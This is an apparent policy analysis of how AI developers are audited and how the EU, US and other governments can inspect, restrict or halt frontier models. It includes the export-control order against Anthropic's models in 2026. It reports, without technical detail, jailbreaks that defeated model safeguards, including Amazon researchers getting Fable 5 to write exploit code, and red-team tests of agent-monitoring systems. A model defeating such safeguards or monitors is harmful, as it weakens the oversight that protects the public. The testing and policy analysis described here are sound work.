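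OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot check this themselves, although METR had seen the redacted material.

### Government tests before a release

Government institutes often test a model before the public can use it. In 2024 Britain's AISI and the American institute now called CAISI jointly examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and compared it with other models. They gave Anthropic their findings before the model's release in October, but Anthropic was free to release it whatever they found. The institutes also attacked the model's safeguards. The American testers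 got past them in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public, and the British testers did so routinely. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) calls the findings preliminary because the institutes had limited time and resources.

Even a test that found no problems would cover only the attacks the testers tried in the time they had. Government testers had also examined Fable 5 before Amazon's researchers found its jailbreak.

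The institutes are publicly funded, so they don't depend on a developer's fees, but they still need its permission to see an unreleased model. AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while CAISI has far fewer resources, according to Brundage and colleagues. They doubt that most governments can hire enough experts or adapt quickly enough to do most of the auditing, and they prefer private auditors under public supervision. Several of them work for organisations that could expect to be hired for this auditing. Their argument about expertise is plausible, but it could equally support a larger budget for the institutes.

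### Why an auditor can't order a halt

A private auditor that discovers a serious danger can warn the developer, qualify its opinion or refuse to sign the report. It can also alert a regulator if the law or its contract allows. It can't order the developer to stop, because an ordinary audit contract gives it only the right to examine the company and report what it finds. A developer could promise not to release a model without the auditor's approval, and a customer or insurer could demand a clean report before doing business. If the developer broke such a promise, the other party would need a court to enforce it.

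A law can require an auditor to report its findings to an official who has the power to act on them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor with a government licence. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then consider an emergency order. It makes sense to separate these jobs because the assessor knows how dangerous the model is, but whoever decides whether to stop it must also consider the people who rely on it.

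### When the company pays

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace it, so the auditor may soften its findings to keep the client, perhaps without realising it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding large debts. The accounting firm EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for about a decade before €1.9 billion of its supposed cash turned out not to exist. These cases show that paid auditors can miss large frauds, but they alone don't prove that the fees were to blame.

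An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year they also rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

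The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the central pool and how much from the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than an AI model's safety. Still, the experiment shows that an audit market can fail badly when clients choose and pay their auditors, and that new rules can largely fix it.

An auditor can depend on a company without taking its money. METR accepted no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It also needs good relations with developers to get access in future. METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing the pressure. An auditor with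 a legal right of access would have less reason to feel that pressure.

The simplest remedy is to forbid any link between the fee and the result. This prevents a company from buying a favourable opinion outright, but the auditor may still want next year's contract. Rotation limits how long the same auditor can work for a company. Under a US law passed after Enron's collapse, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must change every five years, although the firm can stay. Rotating whole firms would be difficult in AI because, by Brundage and colleagues' estimate, only a few hundred people do specialised safety evaluations full-time. Accountants often worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, and a specialised AI auditor could easily exceed that because there are so few frontier developers.

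Licensing gives a public body the power to exclude bad auditors, but it works only if somebody checks the auditors' work. Pooled fees address the conflict of interest more directly, if the pool's administrators also choose the auditor. Every developer would pay a levy, and none could dismiss an auditor for a harsh report. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues did not endorse a particular model, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. The Gujarat results support a pool, with random assignment and regular checks on the auditors.

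### Bills and promises in 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would base a developer's duties on its size over the previous three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. The auditor's pay could not depend on the results, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

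Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need an IVO, which would judge whether the framework was good enough. The IVO's reviews would have protections that METR's work at OpenAI lacked. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the company and the government at the same time, so the company couldn't hold back bad news. The company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge the plan. A redacted version would have to be public within 30 days of the company receiving the report. Federal officials could ask for the full version and challenge excessive redactions.

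The bill is less clear about access. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says IVOs would have access to unredacted records "at any time", but the bill itself requires "timely access upon request" to whatever is reasonably necessary for the assessment. Under that wording, an IVO would have to request access first, so it couldn't arrive unannounced, and a company could spend weeks disputing what is necessary.

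Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose its own IVO. The bill leaves most of the rules on conflicts of interest to later regulations, and its sections on auditors and IVOs require neither rotation nor pooled fees. An IVO would have one strong reason to be strict, because it would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Injured people would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, so discipline would depend heavily on the regulator. The bill is still a proposal, and nobody yet holds an IVO licence.

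California lawmakers considered other designs in 2025. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. The defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by auditors. Neither bill became law that year.

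The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for auditing, transparency and incident reporting about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors aim this clause at closely related state laws, and Trahan's office names Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. If the federal IVOs proved too close to the industry, a state could not then require stricter audits of its own.

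Developers can let inspectors in without waiting for Congress. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a warning while there is still time to act, whereas METR's team reached OpenAI 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

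Similar work had begun before the pledges. In March, METR (2026) described a test for weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. The tester spent three weeks embedded in the company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Anthropic received a 26-page report, but only some of METR's staff received even a redacted version. METR published more detailed findings in May.

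In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's equivalent system and found several new vulnerabilities. In October and November METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. This work is useful, but each project had a fixed task, so it does not yet show that either company has accepted a permanent evaluator with a right to see incidents as they happen.

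The White House accord also provides for an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee. Its six signatories give it a wider reach than the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI. But no court can enforce it, so a company would face no legal penalty for choosing a lenient auditor or appointing none.

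## What can the EU and other governments order on their own markets?

Under the AI Act, inspections in the European Union no longer require the developer's consent. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine a developer for refusing, even if the model turns out to be safe.

These powers cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The most capable count as models "with systemic risk", and their developers must also find and reduce dangers that could affect the whole EU. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does the daily work. It informs or consults the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state.

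### From an alert to a fine

| Step | Who decides | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model meets the test for systemic risk |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission | The information is necessary to check compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting the Board | The information received is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
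| Request to reduce a risk (Article 93) | The Commission | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | The Commission | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission, with review by the EU's Court of Justice | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

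The Commission can request information without an alert, and it can investigate a model with systemic risk without asking for documents first.

Suppose an American company with a turnover of €20 billion sells a model called Heron in Europe, and independent researchers report that Heron can plan an attack on a power grid. The scientific panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, could send the Commission an alert about Heron. At least 31 members would have to vote for it, because the panel's rules require a simple majority of the members, according to Springlex's unofficial copy, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to set out the facts and its reasons in the alert. The alert would not oblige Heron's developer to do anything, but it would give the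 Commission grounds to start asking questions.

The Commission then writes to the developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the letter must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The Commission doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing to send it. The developer must reply, and it remains responsible for any false or missing information even if its lawyers wrote the answer.

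Suppose the developer sends test results only for the public version of Heron, with every filter switched on. The AI Office could reasonably call that insufficient and open an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through an API or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, specifies that it can ask for the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the inspectors do, which helps keep their test questions secret.

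METR's researchers had none of these rights at OpenAI. The Commission can appoint outside experts like them to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. Excluding everyone with such a contract might rule out most of the few people who can do the work.

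If the evaluation shows that Heron's filters are easy to defeat, the Commission can request measures to reduce the risk. The AI Office may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to add a better classifier, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. If the promise proves inadequate, the Commission could request that the developer restrict Heron in Europe, withdraw it or recall it.

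As the table shows, a request to reduce a systemic risk must rest on a serious concern substantiated by an evaluation. Article 93, as published by the European Commission, sets no such condition for a recall, which is far more drastic. A developer could still argue that a recall was disproportionate, because EU law generally forbids authorities to go further than their purpose requires. But the Court of Justice would have to decide how much evidence this principle requires.

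Heron's developer also has procedural rights. Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) takes them from an older product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The Commission must give the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to challenge it. It must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it takes the measure. By contrast, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the American order in June.

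Article 93 uses the word "request", but a company can be fined for ignoring one. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Heron's developer, which has a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it would be 15% of annual revenue.

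The Commission can separately fine a developer for refusing access for an evaluation, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. But if the developer pays and keeps selling Heron, the Commission cannot itself turn the model off.

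### Stopping a model before the hearing

If an attack on a power grid were days away, there would be no time for a dialogue and two rounds of written argument. In urgent cases, the product safety law lets an authority act before hearing the company, provided it does so as soon as possible afterwards and promptly reviews the measure.

*Implementing Regulation 2026/1755* lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This is the closest EU equivalent to an emergency order. The Commission must show an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also find, at first sight, that the developer has broken the Act. The regulation sets no maximum length for the measures.

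A developer could challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The European Parliament and the member states wrote the AI Act, and its articles on the Commission's powers do not mention such measures. The Commission added them in a regulation that the Act lets it adopt to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Keeping a model off a market of about 450 million people arguably goes beyond setting detailed arrangements. The penalty for defying an interim measure is also unclear, because the list of punishable acts in Article 101 doesn't mention interim measures.

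### Entering a company's offices

The AI Act's articles on models give the Commission no express right to enter a building, though it has that right for many finished products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most products that a company builds on its own model. These would usually include a chatbot sold by the model's developer.

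The Office's inspectors may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help and can call the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the search is neither arbitrary nor excessive but cannot decide whether it is necessary.

The Office can also impose daily penalties until a company submits to an inspection or obeys an order. These are capped at 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for a company with €20 billion a year. At that rate, the penalties would take more than seven months to reach €600 million.

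These rights would be of limited use with Heron, because the researchers and the weights were in California. Inspectors could search the developer's Dublin office, but they would find lawyers and sales staff there.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Limited staff may be one reason for this approach. Before the powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

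The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

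Mondaq describes two sets of EU letters to AI companies. One asked about safety, security and independent testing, and went to an undisclosed number of companies, including some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed away from the informal talks. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) linked the letters to the summer's security incidents, but those incidents explain only some of them. On Mondaq's account, most of the dozens of companies had to answer questions about copyright and transparency.

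The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead recipients into thinking that a reply is optional. For finished products, the July amendment defines a simple request as one that a company may decline to answer. Article 91 has no such exception for models, and Mondaq describes the requests as legally binding, so a developer that declined to answer would risk a fine.

In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. A Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get these models under control. Mätzler reported that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing.

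By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have announced any evaluation, restriction or fine under these articles. An evaluation could be under way in private, since Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce one. The Commission has been willing to punish large American companies under other laws. In July it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. Four months is too short to tell whether it is reluctant to use its powers over models.

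### Stopping a service through privacy or content law

Governments had already used laws written for other purposes to stop AI services. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It used Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante also objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training and did not check users' ages.

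ChatGPT can't answer a question without processing what the user has typed, so an order about data in effect applied to the whole service. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, though many could get round the block with software that hid their location. OpenAI restored the service at the end of April, after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. None of these changes reduced the model's ability to do anything dangerous.

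The Garante moved just as quickly against DeepSeek in January 2025. It asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected, and they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante rejected this answer because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January it ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data. The order could not affect people who downloaded the weights of DeepSeek's R1 and ran the model on their own computers, because DeepSeek never received their data.

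Governments can also use laws on illegal content to stop a service. In January 2026 users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and of children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the Philippines followed soon afterwards. A government that blocks a website this way orders local internet providers to do it, so it doesn't need the foreign company's cooperation. Malaysia lifted its block later that month, and Indonesia did so conditionally at the start of February, after X's owner had promised stronger safeguards.

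The Commission took a slower route, opening a formal investigation of X over the same images under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Asian governments stopped the service within days, but they also cut off everyone who used Grok for harmless purposes.

Privacy and content laws can stop a service quickly because officials need to show only a breach of the particular law, not that a model is dangerous in general. For the same reason, these laws are poorly suited to catastrophic risks. A model that helps an expert attack a power grid may handle personal data lawfully and produce no illegal images.

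### Registration in China and voluntary tests in Britain

In China, a company needs official clearance before it opens most chatbots to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the system and had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

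Under technical guidance from 2024, a company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Many of the questions concern political content, so a registered model has not necessarily passed a serious test of its ability to help with a cyberattack.

Registration gives the state a strong position because the company has no public users to lose yet. But the measures exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer their service to the public in China, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without registering.

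Britain has almost the reverse arrangement. AISI examines dangerous capabilities in depth, but no law requires a developer to hand over a model or lets the institute delay its release. If AISI's testers found that Heron could attack a power grid, they could warn ministers, but the developer could still release it.

Other British regulators have powers to stop a service. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site that seriously breaks the Online Safety Act. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully. Like the Italian and Malaysian authorities, these regulators would first need a breach of the laws they enforce, and an AI system does not breach those laws by being good at hacking.

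Under voluntary testing, developers may show more to an institute because it can't punish them. But Britain has to rely on the developer, or on another country's regulator, to act on what its own experts find.

### Selling in Europe and training abroad

The AI Act's first stated purpose, according to the text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, is to improve the functioning of the EU's internal market. The Act applies to any company that places a model on that market, wherever the company is based. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, as well as purely military systems.

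The Commission can still get some information about models in training. Developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and the AI Office can ask about their internal tests and safeguards. But the Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model covers only its availability on the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for sale, so there would have been nothing to recall from the European market.

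International law sets a firmer limit by barring a state from sending officials to enforce its laws in another country without that country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case in 1927. The EU may therefore attach conditions to what foreign companies sell on its territory, but its inspectors can't enter a data centre in Texas and shut down a training run without US consent, even if the AI Act authorised it.

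The Commission can put economic pressure on a company instead. Suppose Heron's developer earns a fifth of its €20 billion annual revenue in the EU. Losing that market would cost it €4 billion a year, so it might well change how it trains its models to stay. If it expected the next model to bring in far more than that elsewhere, it could leave the EU and keep training as before. A fine would be hard to collect from a company with no assets left in the EU, because courts in other countries generally do not enforce foreign penalties.

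Withdrawing a model from Europe would also do little to protect Europeans from an attack launched with it elsewhere. Stopping the training itself requires authority over the company or its computers, and for the largest American developers, the United States holds most of that authority.

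## What can US authorities order under existing law?

No federal statute gives US officials a general power to inspect a frontier model or order its developer to switch it off. When the Commerce Department wanted to stop Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it used export control law. Anthropic complied within hours, and the government withdrew the order before any court ruled on it.

### From a voluntary review to a shutdown

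On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed an executive order calling for voluntary government reviews of AI models before release. S&P Global (2026) reported that officials and developers would choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. Agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An executive order directs government departments, so a developer that declined to take part would not break any law.

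Anthropic launched its two models a week later, on 9 June. Amazon's researchers then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, saying that until further notice it needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. A person who wilfully breaks US export law can go to prison for up to 20 years, so a company has good reason to comply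 with an order before contesting it.

The legal term "foreign person" is narrower in one way than "foreign national", the term in Anthropic's announcement, because it excludes US permanent residents. Under the legal term, an Indian engineer with a green card could have kept using Fable 5, but a colleague on a temporary visa could not. Anthropic could not tell the two apart, so everyone lost access.

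### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable and described the order as a reluctant last resort.

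Anthropic replied on 12 June that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. By the end of the month, the company had tested other models on the same material. It reported that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 did not deprive anyone of the demonstrated ability. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The government could answer that the same technique might have unlocked something worse on other software, though it has not published evidence that it did.

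Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon's researchers wrote the report, but only unnamed sources have said that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised it with officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), declined to confirm or deny this at a House hearing in July.

Sacks publicly claimed that Anthropic had refused, but he had already left his White House post. Anthropic did not address the claim in its posts of 12 and 30 June. Officials have a much better reason for a drastic order when a developer refuses to fix a serious fault than when it has had no chance to fix it.

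### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. For the previous two weeks, some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem had needed a licence to access the models. Axios reported that the controls on Fable 5 remained and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

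On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In explaining the decision, he referred to a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means an item ends up with someone other than its intended user, such as a foreign army.

Anthropic published four commitments the same day:

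- It would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and assign staff to help with the tests.
- It would report significant jailbreaks and misuse quickly, and share new safeguards so that officials could test them.
- It would provide research teams and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- It would work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

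Anthropic was already doing some of this work. Lutnick's letter of 26 June had credited the company with committing to work on "protocols and standards and releases", so the promises appear to be part of what Anthropic gave in exchange for relief. Neither side appears to have published an agreement that makes them binding. The government also kept some influence after the licence requirement ended, because Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about which other partners should get Mythos 5.

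OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners without any public licence letter, and it told officials who those partners were. Kessler told members at the July hearing that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. The review is still voluntary in law, but a developer that has seen a rival lose its best product for 18 days may not feel free to decline.

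### How one letter can create a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control exports of items with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through rules called the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Most exports need no licence. BIS usually imposes a licence requirement by adding an item to a public list.

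BIS can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In August 2022, for example, officials told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China, and a public rule followed in October.

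To apply this tool to Anthropic, Commerce had to establish that the models were items the regulations cover and that giving a foreign person access to them counted as an export. Under the regulations, an export can occur within the United States. If a company in Chicago shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer on a temporary visa, the regulations treat this as an export to Brazil, which lawyers call a deemed export.

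Commerce also needed a power to require a licence for the export, and Lutnick cited two. One was a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The other was a section of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817, which covers emerging technologies essential to national security. Either would have been enough, but only if using a model was an export.

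The licence requirement was close to a ban. Anthropic could in theory have applied for a licence, but the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption that it will refuse them, according to its *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

A programmer in Canada might ask Fable 5 to find a mistake in software for drafting court papers. The model would run on a server in the United States and send back a few lines of corrected code. She would never receive the weights, so she couldn't run the model if Anthropic cut her off.

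In a November 2014 opinion on a similar arrangement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that a company does not export software to customers who use it in the cloud without downloading it (BIS, 2014; DeButts, 2014). The opinion followed two others, from 2009 and 2011. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies have relied widely on all three and that BIS still had them on its website in June. An agency can change its interpretation of a rule, but Lutnick did not explain the change in his letter.

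Commerce's legal position is no stronger when the foreign user is inside the United States. A deemed export requires a "release", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Release* defines as revealing technology or source code to a foreign person, or exchanging it with one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user sees neither technology nor source code. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

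Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, nevertheless called the government's legal framework "facially plausible". He was writing on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, and his answer depended on what Commerce was trying to control. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees who handle them, not customers.

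The regulations already control some of the information needed to build hacking tools, so an answer from the model that contains such information could also count as technology. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick named the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item the answers would help someone build. Most of the answers also did not exist yet. The theory might support a ban on sending working attack code to China, but offers little support for a ban on repairing a Canadian company's legal software.

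Commerce's best argument for controlling access itself may be distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access starts to resemble a slow transfer of the technology. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

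That comparison works only for users inside the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* puts the exception for running code in the rule on deemed exports, but a separate rule covers sending any item abroad "in any manner". The cloud opinions are a better defence for the programmer in Canada.

Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than the phrase "facially plausible" suggests. He also thought it far from clear that remote use of a model was an export, and he expected Commerce to defend a complete ban as a precaution against weak safeguards. That rationale can explain why officials want the power to impose a ban, but Congress must still have granted it.

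A bill before Congress makes Commerce's position harder to defend. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access to items that the export rules already cover. Its supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. That reading is reasonable but not decisive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to clarify a power that an agency already has, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what both chambers meant in 2018. The bill was still pending when Commerce wrote to Anthropic, and it does not appear to have become law since.

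Whether export controls cover AI models at all is also unsettled. A Biden administration rule added some model weights to the export control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration did not enforce the rule and announced in May that it would rescind it. The law firm Mayer Brown knew of no earlier case in which the Commerce Department had treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology.

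The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for software already widely available. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them could download it. Anthropic would have struggled to argue both that it had distributed the model to the public and that using the model transferred nothing.

### From military intelligence to every foreign user

Even if access is an export, section 744.22 was an odd basis for a worldwide order. It concerns military intelligence in named countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, and lets BIS require a licence for "specific exports". Lutnick's order covered every foreign person in every country. Commerce could defend that scope by arguing that a Chinese officer might use a Canadian account, since the regulation also covers diversion. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities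 gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but found no precedent for using that concern to control access by everyone.

Section 4817 has no such list of countries, but its procedures are more demanding. In the text published by FindLaw, the Secretary may control technology "identified pursuant to" an earlier process, which involves several government departments and must include a period for public comment. The Secretary can then impose interim controls by writing to a company. The section allows this letter to replace a published regulation, but does not state that the Secretary can skip identifying the technology first. Commerce might argue that Congress allowed interim letters because emergencies leave no time for consultation.

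Kessler told the House hearing that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He said BIS does not necessarily consult other departments on "is informed" letters the way it does on licence applications. His account is consistent with 744.22, which mentions no such review, but is harder to reconcile with section 4817 unless the departments had already identified models like these as an emerging technology.

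Section 4817 also expressly bars the Secretary from controlling anything described in 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which protects the export of information and "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard essay treats this protection as a limit on economic sanctions that the export regulations lack. That may be true of controls under section 744.22, but not of controls under section 4817. In 2020 federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of the same protection. No judge has decided whether it covers a model's answers.

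### Why nobody got a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation software, sued the government in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion employed developers in Canada and had been building Fable 5 into its products. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. Legion also relied on the protection for informational materials and asked the judge to cancel the order.

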